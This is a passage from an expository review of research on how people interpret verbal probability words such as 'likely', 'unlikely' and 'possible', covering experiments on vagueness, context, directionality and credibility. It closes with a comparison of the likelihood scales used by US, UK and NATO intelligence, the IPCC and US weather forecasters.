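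This doesn't necessarily contradict the "modest" variation in Mosteller and Youtz. With samples of this size, a gap of five or ten points between studies is enough to fail the test, but it might not matter to someone drawing up a likelihood scale. But some gaps are much wider. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, Andreadis, Chan and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of lay people and found averages from 7% to 21% for "rare" and from 34% to 71% for "common".

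Studies can report the same average for a word even when readers disagree about what it means. If half of people took "likely" to mean 60% and the other half 90%, every large study would report an average near 75%. In Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz's *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, 115 students gave numbers for "likely" that ran from 50 to 95%. The students also gave a range for each phrase and picked the phrases that suited each number. The three methods agreed closely, so the scatter isn't a product of one way of asking. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, a review of the field by Budescu and Wallsten (1995), reports that people who simply ranked the words sometimes put them in different orders, so differences in how people use the number scale can't explain all of the scatter.

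Agreement also depends heavily on the word. In Wark's survey of intelligence analysts, 90% gave "probably" a number within ten points of the most common answer, but only 53% did so for "possibly". Answers for "serious possibility" clustered around two separate numbers. Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as the exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) report in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that studies of how people read and use the word have put it anywhere from 17 to 89%.

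The most likely reason is the ambiguity Kent ran into, between "not ruled out" and "improbable". The quiz didn't include "possible" by itself, but the four phrases with the widest spread were "realistic possibility", "could happen", "might happen" and "may happen", which are all ambiguous in the same way. British intelligence officially uses "realistic possibility" for a 40–50% chance.

Writers differ in the likelihood words they choose as much as readers differ in how they interpret them. In *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks Is Unlikely to Exist*, Harris, Tran and colleagues asked 49 ear, nose and throat surgeons to list the words they use when telling patients about surgical risks. The surgeons listed 84 expressions, 56 of which appeared on only one surgeon's list. But when Dhami and Wallsten had people build their own vocabularies of likelihood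 words, they found that phrases at the same rank in different people's vocabularies had similar meanings, even when the phrases were different. You can therefore guess the number a colleague means by a phrase quite well if you know where it ranks among their other phrases, which you can't learn from one sentence in one report.

### How well does each probability fit the word?

A translation study collects one number per person for each word, so its results don't show why the answers vary. Each reader may have an exact meaning for "likely" that differs from other readers' meanings, or all of them may think the word covers everything from 60 to 85% and name a number from somewhere in that range.

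Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) found a way to separate them, which Budescu and Wallsten describe in their review. They treated a likelihood word as a category that probabilities can belong to more or less, just as 20°C can be more or less "warm".

1. Take one person and one word, say "likely".
2. Show the person two spinners, each with a different share of its area marked, so that each displays a probability without a number.
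3. Ask which spinner better fits the word, and how much better.
4. Repeat with many pairs of spinners, and work out from the answers how well each probability fits.
5. Put the results on a scale from 0, for a probability that the word doesn't cover at all, to 1, for a perfect example.

The resulting curve is that person's membership function for the word. Later work showed that people can rate each probability directly, which is quicker and gives nearly the same curve.

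Suppose someone's membership values for "likely" are 0.2 at 50%, 0.6 at 60%, 1 at 70%, 0.8 at 80% and 0.4 at 90%, and zero at the other probabilities tested. The best single translation is the peak, 70%. Another is the average of the probabilities, weighted by how well each one fits:

(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) / (0.2 + 0.6 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.4) = 2.16 / 3 = 72%.

"Likely" covers 50 to 90% at its broadest, but only 60 to 80% if we require a membership of at least 0.5. A membership of 0.8 at 80% means that 80% is a good but imperfect example of "likely", not that there is an 80% chance the speaker had 80% in mind. The memberships of different percentages therefore don't have to add up to 1.

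Drawing a separate curve for each person lets researchers measure vagueness and disagreement separately. The width of one person's curve shows how vague the word is to that person, and the distance between two people's curves shows how far they disagree. Both turned out to be large. When Wallsten and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest probability a word could stand for, the typical range was about 10 points for "almost certain" and "almost impossible" and more than 50 points for "possible". So readers disagree with one another about "possible", and many would also each accept it for very different probabilities. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, mention physicians for whom it spans 63 points.

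People's curves also differ in shape. In an experiment Budescu and Wallsten published in 1990, a quarter of the curves for "unlikely" fell steadily as the probability rose, so for those people the word fit the smallest chances best. Another 67% peaked at a higher probability, which means the word fit very small chances less well. For these people, calling a one-in-a-thousand risk "unlikely" overstates it.

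The curves seem to reflect more than the odd laboratory task used to produce them. People gave much the same judgments when they repeated the task, and their curves predicted which of two words they would choose, in a different task, as the better description of a single spinner. The curves also helped to predict how quickly people could decide which of two expressions meant the higher probability.

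It is less clear how much of the overall spread comes from vagueness and how much from disagreement. In several studies where people translated the same words into numbers twice, their answers differed far less from their own earlier ones than from other people's. But when 20 people described 11 spinners in their own words six times, the variation in each person's use of a word exceeded the variation between people in about half the cases. The distinction matters because an agreed definition could make people's curves more alike without necessarily making them narrower.

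Readers don't treat numerical probabilities as exact either. Shapiro and Wallsten (1994) had people mark the highest and lowest meaning of words and of numerical probabilities on an unnumbered scale. The ranges were narrower for numbers than for words, but they weren't zero.

### What the sentence is about

The number people attach to a word also changes with the event it describes. One influence is the base rate, or how often that kind of event happens. In experiments by Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), also described in Budescu and Wallsten's review, people gave "probable" a higher number when it described snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than when it described snow there in October. Across nine words, the numbers averaged more than 11 points higher for common events than for rare ones. The gap was larger for words such as "likely" and "possible" than for words such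 as "improbable".

Professional training didn't stop weather forecasters from reading the same word differently in different contexts. US forecasters at the time could use "chance" in rain forecasts only for probabilities of 30 to 50%. When Wallsten and colleagues gave forecasters sentences about other subjects, the forecasters took a "chance" that a twisted ankle was sprained rather than broken to mean 39% on average, and a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot to mean 18%.

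The word may not have changed its meaning in these cases. Someone told that snow is "probable" in October has two pieces of information, the forecaster's word and their own knowledge of October. If they answer 60%, they may think the forecaster meant 60%, or they may think the forecaster meant 75% and is too confident. Averaged over the group, the answers looked like a mixture of the word's ordinary number and the base rate. But when Shapiro and Wallsten asked the same people for both base rates and translations, they found that the mixture might be an artefact of this averaging. They also found that base rates affected how people read numerical probabilities. Since "70%" presumably means the same thing in October as in any other month, this suggests that at least some readers were adding their own views.

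The number of possible outcomes also affects how people interpret a phrase. Tsao and Wallsten (1994) found that the membership function for "even chance" peaked at 50% when there were two alternatives and at 25% when there were four. People may take "even" to mean that each outcome is equally likely, so readers could misunderstand a writer who means 50% when there are more than two outcomes.

Context can make readers disagree more about what a likelihood word means. In Beyth-Marom (1982), political forecasters translated 14 common terms into numbers, first in isolation and then within paragraphs from their own organisation's reports. For most terms, they disagreed more when they had the paragraph. Beyth-Marom suggested that other vague words in the paragraphs also needed interpreting, that the forecasters drew on their own opinions about the events, and that how good or bad the outcomes seemed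 may have influenced their answers. Wark's survey found a similar effect for one word, "probably", on which agreement among analysts dropped from 90% to 71% when it appeared in a sentence about a country's economy. The most common answers hardly changed, however, so context seems to have spread out the analysts' answers without shifting the middle much.

### Does a severe outcome change the meaning?

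Weber and Hilton (1990) gave people medical scenarios containing likelihood words and asked them to judge what each word meant, how severe the condition was and how common it was. On average, people gave the words higher numbers when the consequences were more severe. But serious illnesses are generally rarer than mild ones, so severity and base rate were correlated in the scenarios. Severity may affect readers only by changing how common they expect the condition to be.

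That explanation predicts the opposite of what Weber and Hilton found. If readers were only adjusting for rarity, they would give a "likely" case of meningitis a lower number than a "likely" cold. Merz and colleagues (1991) did find lower numbers for more severe outcomes with some expressions, which the base rate can explain. It can't explain the higher numbers in Weber and Hilton's study, and if anything it would have hidden part of a true severity effect. Cancer patients in a study by Sutherland and colleagues (1991), however, read the words in much the same way whether the side effect of a blood transfusion was illness or death.

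Later experiments that held the base rate fixed show that severity has an effect of its own, at least sometimes. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) compared deafness with insomnia, two equally common complications, and people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness. Ulmer and colleagues report that Harris and Corner (2011) also found higher numbers for more severe events after controlling for base rates.

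This may not be a change in the word's meaning. Speakers hedge more when the consequences are serious, and listeners seem to allow for it. A patient who hears that deafness is "possible" may suspect that the doctor is being gentle and adjust the number upwards. On this account, "possible" means the same in both sentences, but the patient makes a different guess about why the doctor chose it. I'd test this by having a source with no reason for tact use the word.

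People tend to infer a higher probability from the same word when the outcome is good than when it is bad. Mullet and Rivet (1991) had children and adolescents rate 24 French expressions about a pupil's chances, and they gave higher ratings on average when the sentence was about passing than when it was about failing. In two lottery experiments, most people inferred a higher probability from the same word for a gain than for a loss. Readers may therefore infer a higher probability from "possible deafness" than from "possible insomnia" and still infer a higher one from a "likely" win than from a "likely" loss.

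### Languages, professions and the assumption of shared meaning

Mosteller and Youtz found that translation into other languages had only mild effects. Vogel and colleagues describe a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants put 23 expressions in roughly the same order but gave them considerably different numbers. Dhami and Mandel report that people reading in a second language have more trouble telling apart words on the same side of 50%. Differences between native English speakers can be tiny. In Kucharski's data, an American's number for a phrase was about 1.03 times a Briton's, so a Briton's 73% would be an American's 75%.

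People in the same profession can still attach very different numbers to the same expression. Kong, Barnett and Mosteller's *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* reports that physicians, medical students and other professionals gave almost the same median numbers for 12 expressions, but individuals within these groups differ a great deal. Harris and colleagues cite a study in which anaesthetists and surgeons put a number on "high risk" of a complication after an operation, and the middle half of their answers ran from 10 to 40%. Patients varied even more and gave higher numbers. Harris and colleagues found the same difference between surgeons and lay people for the words that surgeons use most. A patient may therefore turn down an operation because of a risk that the surgeon thinks is much smaller.

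Brun and Teigen (1988) found that most people are unaware of how ambiguous likelihood words are and how much other people's readings of them vary. Dhami and Mandel report that speakers' and listeners' judgments of whether they have understood each other are unrelated to whether they have. Budescu and Wallsten call this an "illusion of communication", and Kent's Board probably had it for years.

### From the questionnaire to the report

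Studies that ask people to put numbers on likelihood words differ from ordinary reading of an intelligence estimate. Participants see many of the words together, which encourages them to spread their answers out, and a strange answer has no consequences. Hamm (1991) found that people agreed more when the words were in order than when they were shuffled. Readers of a report see only a few such words, pages apart, and aren't reading to assign each one a number.

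A single number also leaves out the range of probabilities a word can cover, which may be what someone making a decision needs most. The road manager should send out the gritting lorries if the chance of ice is above 12.5%. The median translation of "unlikely" is 20%, which means sending them out, but a tenth of the quiz takers put the word at 5% or less. If the manager thinks "unlikely" covers anything from 5 to 30%, a translation study doesn't show which part of that range will determine the decision. Budescu and Wallsten assume, without having tested it directly, that people keep a word's meaning vague for as long as they can and narrow it only when they must act.

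In the experiments closest to a real decision, money depended on the outcome. In Budescu and Wallsten's 1990 study, one person, the forecaster, saw a spinner and described the chance in words. A second person, the bidder, couldn't see the spinner and used the description to bid for a gamble. Judged by the bidder's own membership functions, the forecaster chose the best available phrase for the intended probability, or one that fitted it perfectly, about half the time, even though the two had never agreed on a vocabulary. But bidders generally took the words to mean something closer to 50% than the forecasters had intended, the same kind of error that made good rain forecasts worthless to the builder with a 70% threshold.

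But the result of a spinner is well defined, and nobody has opinions about it. Wark tried sentences from finished intelligence documents, with the names of countries changed. In one, the writers said that the North Koreans had shown respect for US power and that "we do not expect them to change this basic attitude". Wark asked how likely this made further provocations against South Korea, and the analysts' answers ranged from 5 to 95%, with three separate peaks. Wark's note calls the question a non-sequitur, since the sentence is about an attitude and not about provocations, but a policy officer deciding whether to reinforce the border would still have had to answer it.

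## Experiments on what likelihood words convey besides a number

A doctor who gives a treatment a 30% chance of working can tell the patient that there is "some possibility" it will help, or that it is "somewhat uncertain" whether it will. Both phrases fit the number, but the first is positive and draws attention to the treatment working, while the second is negative and draws attention to it failing. Karl Halvor Teigen, a psychologist at the University of Oslo, called this property of likelihood words directionality. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture looking back on almost forty years of this research, Teigen (2025) reports that people would try a treatment with "some possibility" of helping but not one whose benefit was "somewhat uncertain".

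In the 1990s, Teigen and Brun devised a test of a phrase's direction that asks people to finish a sentence. After "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because ...", people give reasons for a rise, such as greater demand. After "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because ...", they give reasons against one, such as new oil fields. People mostly agree about a phrase's direction even when they disagree about its number.

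A phrase's direction is separate from how high a probability it conveys. In an early experiment by Teigen, one forecaster said it was "possible" that oil would reach $20, and another said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told a different group that oil had reached $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right, and two-thirds chose the first. The forecaster who gave the higher probability would have the better Brier score, so this group doesn't seem to have judged the forecasters by their probabilities.

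### "Unlikely" and scientific agreement

The largest set of experiments on direction concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC's official list of terms uses "unlikely" for chances below 33%. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared such terms with positive phrases for similar probabilities in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. They registered their plans in advance.

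In the first experiment, 301 UK residents did four tasks, each with one of four phrases chosen at random. They gave the phrase a number. They completed a flood forecast with either "it is close to the river" or "it is far from the river". They imagined a scientist in a televised discussion using the phrase about a 3°C temperature rise, and judged whether the scientist agreed with the others. They also used a graph of sea-level projections to choose a rise that fitted the phrase.

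| Phrase | Average number | Chose the reason against a flood | Thought the scientist agreed / disagreed | Chose a rise outside the projected range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is unlikely | 19% | 91% | 15% / 53% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 28% / 35% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 25% / 26% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 34% / 22% | 23% |

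The numbers are nearly the same, but the other columns differ. "The likelihood is low" has a negative direction without containing a negation, and "a small probability" is only weakly positive. A second experiment with 481 people compared only "unlikely" and "a small possibility", with similar results. This time people gave "unlikely" a slightly higher number (24% against 19%), so a lower number can't explain why "unlikely" made them think of reasons against the event.

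People may hear disagreement in "unlikely" because speakers often use negative phrases to contradict someone. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people tended to call a 30% chance "unlikely" if someone had just estimated 50%, but "a chance" if the estimate had been 10%. A televised discussion makes this reading more likely, so the third experiment used newspaper headlines and asked participants how many of 100 climate scientists would agree. For 2°C of warming in Australia, their estimates were 1.17 standard deviations higher for "a small possibility" than for "unlikely", a very large effect. For a fall in African rainfall, the difference was only 0.21 standard deviations.

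The fifth experiment attributed the forecast to the IPCC itself, which exists to summarise what scientists agree on. On average, people thought 42 of 100 scientists would agree that warming was "unlikely" to reach 3°C, 59 that there was "a small probability" of it, and 62 that there was "a 10–33% probability". They thought only 40 would agree that it was "likely that global warming will not reach 3°C". That sentence uses a positive likelihood word, so the word "unlikely" isn't the only cause of low estimates. Readers who expect severe warming may doubt that most scientists would endorse any sentence that plays it down.

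The sixth experiment supports this explanation. Among 873 people, "unlikely" lowered perceived agreement about UK temperatures when the forecast was about exceeding 2.3°C, a rise many people already expected, but made no significant difference when the figure was 4.1°C. For winter rainfall, the wording had no overall effect on perceived agreement or on how much evidence people thought supported the forecast. The effect is clearest when the sentence denies something readers believe, so it seems too general to conclude that "unlikely" undermines a scientific consensus.

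In the fifth experiment, people's concern about climate change was also about the same for all four sentences. Responses did differ in the sixth, but there people were asked how much concern the statement was meant to arouse, not how much they felt.

### Words for amounts

The last column of the table shows a different problem. In the second experiment, participants saw a bar chart of 200 climate model results, with sea-level rises from 50 to 90 cm, and completed the sentence "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise ... cm". About 60% chose a rise that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% when the sentence used "a small possibility" instead. The 86% who answered every question about the chart correctly chose such values just as often, so misreading the chart doesn't explain the result. A scientist who calls a 90 cm rise "unlikely" because only a few models show it may therefore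 leave readers thinking that none do.

People may call an amount "likely" even when its probability is small. Teigen describes a study in which people saw a chart of possible costs for a highway. The chart showed a 16% chance that the cost would be between 100 and 110 million dollars, in the middle of the distribution, and 79% of people called this "likely". Few said the same of the highest or lowest costs, though each of those ranges also had a 16% chance. People seem to call an amount likely when it is typical, whereas they tend to complete "the battery can last ... hours" with an extreme value.

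Teigen concludes that the numbers in official likelihood scales apply only to yes-or-no events. This is probably right for a sentence such as "the cost is likely to be 105 million". A writer can avoid the problem by turning the amount into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the cost will exceed 110 million.

### Implied advice

A listener may also take a likelihood word as a recommendation. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 601 people in the US and Canada to imagine a financial adviser's forecast that a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to increase substantially, or that it had "about a 25% chance" or "about a 75% chance" of doing so. Participants rated how clearly the forecast conveyed the probability and how clearly it conveyed a recommendation. "Unlikely" conveyed the recommendation more clearly than the probability, and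 "25%" did the reverse, each by about half a standard deviation. The differences were much smaller for the high-probability forecasts, and the one for "likely" wasn't statistically significant.

This result has some problems. The question named the recommendation ("to invest" or "to not invest"), so participants didn't have to infer it. One sentence in the results also says the low number conveyed the recommendation more clearly than the word did, which contradicts the paper's discussion and is probably a slip.

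The finding makes sense under the cost-loss model, though. Whether a 25% chance of a large gain is a good bet depends on the price and on what the investor can afford to lose. If the adviser gives only the number, the investor can make that judgment. "Unlikely" sounds as if the adviser, who may know nothing about the investor's finances, has already made it and decided against the stock.

Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, tested whether direction changes what people do. In a computer game, 55 volunteers from a university read landslide forecasts and decided whether to evacuate an area. The forecasts used either the IPCC's terms or positive versions such as "a small probability". A correct evacuation earned 20 points, a needless one cost 5, and failing to evacuate before a landslide cost 50. If the chance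 of a landslide is p, evacuating is the better choice when

20p − 5(1 − p) > −50p,

which means whenever p is above 1/15, or about 7%.

People evacuated more often after the positive phrases. They failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6% of decisions, compared with 11% after the IPCC's terms, but evacuated needlessly in 31%, compared with 17%. They made more mistakes overall but earned more points, because the game penalized a missed landslide ten times as heavily as a false alarm. If the penalties had been reversed, the same caution would have lost them points. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest negative wording where false alarms do more harm, as in criminal justice.

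### When the "unlikely" event happens

When a well-calibrated forecaster calls 20% chances "unlikely", one in five of these events will still happen. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, reports three experiments on how such outcomes affect a forecaster's credibility. In the first, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of how likely lava was to travel 3.5 km, and then learned that it had gone further. The volcanologist lost credibility whatever the wording, but lost most after saying "unlikely" and least after saying "20% likelihood". Saying "unlikely (20% likelihood)" also damaged credibility more than giving the number alone. In the later experiments, on floods and forest fires, forecasters who gave a range such as "10–30%" kept as much credibility as those who gave a single number.

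However, the wording made no difference to whether people said they would evacuate next time, and no consistent difference to how much they said they would pay for insurance. Many said they would evacuate just to be safe.

Jenkins and colleagues recommend numbers for "unlikely" events, but they studied only cases where the unlikely event happened. Collins and Mandel also studied cases where it didn't. When two advisers had given a stock a low chance of rising and it rose, the one who had said "25%" kept more credibility than the one who had said "unlikely", but when the stock fell, the one who had said "unlikely" had more. A smaller experiment with 258 people had found the same pattern. In both experiments, it didn't matter whether the adviser used a number or a word when the probability was high.

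These results suggest that a forecaster who cares only about reputation might do better to say "unlikely". In the larger experiment, the word lowered the forecaster's credibility by 0.80 standard deviations when the stock rose and raised it by 0.46 when the stock fell. If the stock really has a 25% chance of rising, the expected gain is 0.75 × 0.46 = 0.35 and the expected loss is 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. This assumes that people remember the forecaster's successes as well as they remember the failures, which seems doubtful when the forecaster called a flood unlikely and it happened.

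Collins and Mandel attribute the pattern to whether the implied advice turned out well. Participants put "unlikely" at 48% on average, which rules out the alternative explanation that they took it to mean much less than 25%. That reading would have made "unlikely" a worse forecast when the stock rose and a better one when it fell. The 48% average is strangely high, and some people may have given the chance that the stock would not rise.

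They also conclude that a forecast's accuracy hardly affects credibility once they account for its implied advice. Their design can't really show this, because the numerical forecasts were always off by either 25 or 75 points, depending only on whether the more probable outcome happened. A statistical control that includes the outcome therefore removes most of what accuracy could explain.

Jenkins and Harris (2018), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, tested direction more directly by comparing words with words. When a flood reached a distance that an expert had judged improbable, 436 participants rated the forecast less correct if the expert had called this "doubtful" than if the expert had called it "a small chance". When a probable flood didn't happen, they rated "a good chance" less correct than "not entirely definite". But in pilot studies people had put "doubtful"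 at 25% and "a small chance" at 30.5%, and "a good chance" at 80% and "not entirely definite" at 70%. In each pair, the phrase rated more correct also had the number closer to the outcome, so direction may not explain the whole difference. In the oil experiment, the forecaster rated more correct had the number further from the outcome, which makes it better evidence for direction, although it is an older and simpler study.

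A writer who wants to avoid blame might choose a vague word because nobody can prove it wrong. Kent suspected his colleagues of this when they defended "may well". But choosing "unlikely" can increase the blame. After the landslide game, participants imagined that a community had stayed put and suffered many casualties. They blamed the forecaster more if the forecast had used the negative terms.

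### Tact

Listeners also consider whether a speaker is trying to be kind. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert explain that "possible" deafness sounds more probable than "possible" insomnia because listeners are more likely to hear the word as politeness when the condition is more severe. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* reports that listeners who think a speaker is being polite or cautious raise their estimate of the probability of a bad outcome, whether the speaker uses words or numbers.

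This correction helps only if speakers use such words to soften bad news, and the evidence is mixed. In an experiment reported in *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty*, people writing letters to give a diagnosis did not use more hedges such as "possibly" and "maybe" when the news was more threatening. Clelland, in a doctoral thesis with eight experiments and 4,143 participants, found that speakers are subtly indirect about uncertain bad news instead of using words like "possibly", though they do use "some" or "many" to play down a threat. A patient who assumes that a doctor said "possible" out of tact may therefore be correcting for softening that didn't happen. *Facework and uncertain reasoning in health communication* warns health professionals about this misunderstanding, and reports that people felt more confident in the conclusions they drew from bad news than from good news.

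### Useful information or hidden advice?

Teigen thinks researchers misrepresent likelihood words when they treat them as imperfect numbers, since words can convey much more than a probability. The study of 30% chances supports this view. If people say "a chance" when the odds are higher than someone has suggested and "unlikely" when they are lower, the listener can infer from the word whether to raise or lower that estimate. This information could have helped readers of the 1951 estimates on Yugoslavia.

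Collins and Mandel take the opposite view for intelligence analysis, where analysts are supposed to inform policy without steering it. An analyst can deny having given the advice implied by "unlikely", and a policymaker can't examine the reasons for unstated advice. Collins and Mandel recommend that analysts give forecasts as numbers and argue explicitly for any advice.

Whether a likelihood word should also imply advice depends largely on whether the speaker chose it freely and knows what the listener stands to lose. A doctor who knows a patient well may reasonably say "a chance" partly to encourage them. Someone writing an official report often has neither advantage. If the rules require "unlikely" for everything below 33%, the word no longer shows which way the writer's opinion leans, but readers may still infer a leaning from it. Readers also have different thresholds for acting, so the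 same implied advice can't suit them all.

Using numbers instead of words doesn't completely remove direction. In the fifth climate experiment, 79% of people thought that "a 10–33% probability" drew attention to warming reaching 3°C, about the same share as for "a small probability". Collins and Mandel's numerical forecasts also contained the word "chance", which may have sounded encouraging.

It isn't clear how strongly any of this affects professional readers. Most participants were lay people in Britain and North America who read a sentence or two about an imaginary situation. An intelligence estimate gives evidence and argument alongside its likelihood words, so a policymaker has less need to guess the analyst's attitude from one word. For a single sentence, Juanchich and colleagues suggest a more neutral wording that calls a 2-metre rise in sea level unlikely and adds that it has a small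 probability. They call this wording cumbersome, but Kent's remedy for an "improbable" that sounded too dismissive was also to use a few more words.

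## The official likelihood scales compared

An official likelihood scale saves readers from guessing what number a writer had in mind, but only if they know whose scale the writer used. The table compares five. The American scale comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which applies to all US intelligence agencies and was issued by the office that coordinates them, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts. NATO has a five-point scale in a draft of its intelligence doctrine. Climate authors use the terms in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).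 The last column shows the rain terms listed by the National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama.

| US intelligence | UK intelligence | NATO | IPCC | US rain forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | "Isolated" or no word: 10% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Highly unlikely: under 10% | Very unlikely: 0–10% | Slight chance: 20% |
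| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–40% | Unlikely: 0–33% | Chance: 30–50% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | Even chance: 40–60% | About as likely as not: 33–66% | |
| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely, probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% | Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 60–70% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Highly likely: over 90% | Very likely: 90–100% | No word: 80–100% |
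| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | | Virtually certain: 99–100% | |

"Likely" starts at 55% for American and British analysts, 60% for NATO analysts and weather forecasters, and 66% for IPCC authors. The upper limits differ more, from 70% in a rain forecast to 100% in an IPCC report. The five ranges overlap only from 66 to 70%. NATO and the IPCC would call an 85% chance "likely", the Americans "very likely" and the British "highly likely". A weather forecaster would write "rain" with no qualifier.

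These differences matter most when one organisation's report feeds into another's. Dhami (2018) notes that intelligence analysts rely on other agencies' earlier reports, so misunderstandings can compound. Suppose a NATO analyst who believes the chance of an attack is 85% writes "likely". An American colleague using Directive 203 might take the word to mean 67.5%, the middle of the American band. If 85% was right, this misreading worsens the expected Brier score by 0.175², or about 0.03, even though both analysts followed their rules.

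The scales disagree just as much about "unlikely". It means 20–45% to American analysts, about 25–35% to British ones, 10–40% to NATO and 0–33% to the IPCC, so the four agree only on 25–33%. The median answer in Kucharski's quiz was 20%, which is below that range. On the British scale, 20% is "highly unlikely", although PHIA chose terms to match the average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Weather forecasters don't use "unlikely" for rain. Their terms for low probabilities, "slight chance" and "chance", both draw attention to the possibility of rain.

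An American intelligence analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility". The American term emphasizes that the event may not happen, and the British term that it may. An IPCC author would call the same chance "about as likely as not". NATO's bands for "unlikely" and "even chance" meet at 40%, so a NATO analyst could use either term.

### When 36% is a "very high likelihood"

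A word's official meaning can also change within one organisation. The National Weather Service's *Graphical Hazardous Weather Outlook* for the area around Melbourne, Florida, calls any chance of 36% or more a "very high likelihood". "High" is 26–35%, "moderate" 16–25%, "low" 6–15% and "very low" 2–5%. In a rain forecast, 36% would round to 40% and be called a "chance" of rain, while under Directive 203, 36% would be "unlikely".

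The forecasters calculate this likelihood by multiplying the chance that the hazard will occur somewhere in the area, which they call confidence, by the share of the area it would affect. If they are 60% sure of damaging winds and expect them across 60% of the area, the likelihood is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, just enough for "very high". With 50% for each, it is 25%, or "moderate". The largest values in the forecasters' key are 90% and 90%, which give 81%, so "very high" covers 36% to 81%.

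The key doesn't explain these thresholds, but they are probably low because severe weather rarely hits any particular spot, so a 36% chance is far above the usual rate and worth preparing for. Readers make a similar adjustment for base rates. Relative labels work well for someone who checks the hazard outlook every day, but anyone who also reads rain forecasts or wants to compare the risk of a tornado with another risk needs the percentages.

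The rain terms involve area too. The National Weather Service defines the probability of precipitation as the chance of a measurable amount at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. If showers are certain to cover 40% of a county, a point chosen at random has a 40% chance of rain. That is why the Birmingham office's table lists "scattered" beside "chance" and "numerous" beside "likely". The Juneau, Alaska, office uses the area words only for convective weather, such as thunderstorms. The meaning of "slight chance" also varies slightly between offices, from 20% in Birmingham and Juneau to 10–20% in a fire-weather key from the Jackson office.

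### Bands that meet, leave gaps or nest

The American bands meet at their edges, which leaves no gaps between 1 and 99% but puts each boundary in two bands. An analyst who believes the chance is exactly 20% can call it "very unlikely" or "unlikely". Estimates will often fall on a boundary, because people prefer round numbers and every boundary is a multiple of five.

The British bands avoid shared boundaries by leaving six gaps of about five points each, so no word covers 77%, for example. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence organisation that developed the original yardstick in the early 2000s, explains that the gaps prevent "a false impression of accuracy". This is not a very good reason, because an analyst at 77% still has to choose between "likely" and "highly likely", and specifying a gap from 75 to 80% takes two numbers, while a shared boundary takes one. The gaps make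 more sense if analysts think only in multiples of five. Every multiple of five from 5 to 95 then has a word except 50, because "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%.

The IPCC avoids a false impression of accuracy more simply, by stating that its categories can have "fuzzy" boundaries.

The IPCC's bands are nested, so everything "very likely" is also "likely", and everything "virtually certain" is both. Mastrandrea and colleagues state explicitly that "likely" covers 66–100%. That range suits an author who can show that a probability is at least 66% but can't tell how much higher it is. But a reader will naturally assume that an author who wrote "likely" had a reason not to write "very likely", and take the word to mean 66–90%.

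Nesting also makes underconfidence harder to detect. If events that American analysts called "likely" happened 97% of the time, the analysts would be badly calibrated, since their range for the word ends at 80%. IPCC authors with the same record would have used the word correctly, because their range extends to 100%, but a reader who took "likely" to mean about 75% would have been misled.

IPCC authors often apply these words to ranges of outcomes. If sea-level rise is "likely" to fall between two values, there may be up to a one-in-three chance that it falls outside them. If the chance is the same on each side, the rise has up to a one-in-six chance of exceeding the upper value. Someone designing a sea wall needs to know that, but could easily mistake the upper value for the worst case.

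### The ends of the scale

The American scale runs from 1 to 99%, so it has no word for a one-in-a-thousand chance. The British scale excludes only 0 and 100%. NATO uses "highly likely" for everything above 90%, so a 91% chance and a 99.9% chance get the same label. The IPCC divides the ends most finely. Besides the seven terms in the table, it allows "extremely likely" for 95–100%, "extremely unlikely" for 0–5% and "more likely than not" for anything above 50%.

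Fine divisions at the low end are important when an improbable event would do great harm. In the earlier example, the road manager grits the roads whenever the chance of ice is above 12.5%. The American "very unlikely" (5–20%), the British "highly unlikely" (10–20%) and NATO's "unlikely" (10–40%) all include chances on both sides of 12.5%, so the manager couldn't decide from any of these terms whether to send out the lorries. The IPCC's "very unlikely" would be enough to decide, because it stops at 10%, but its "unlikely" also includes chances on both sides of the threshold.

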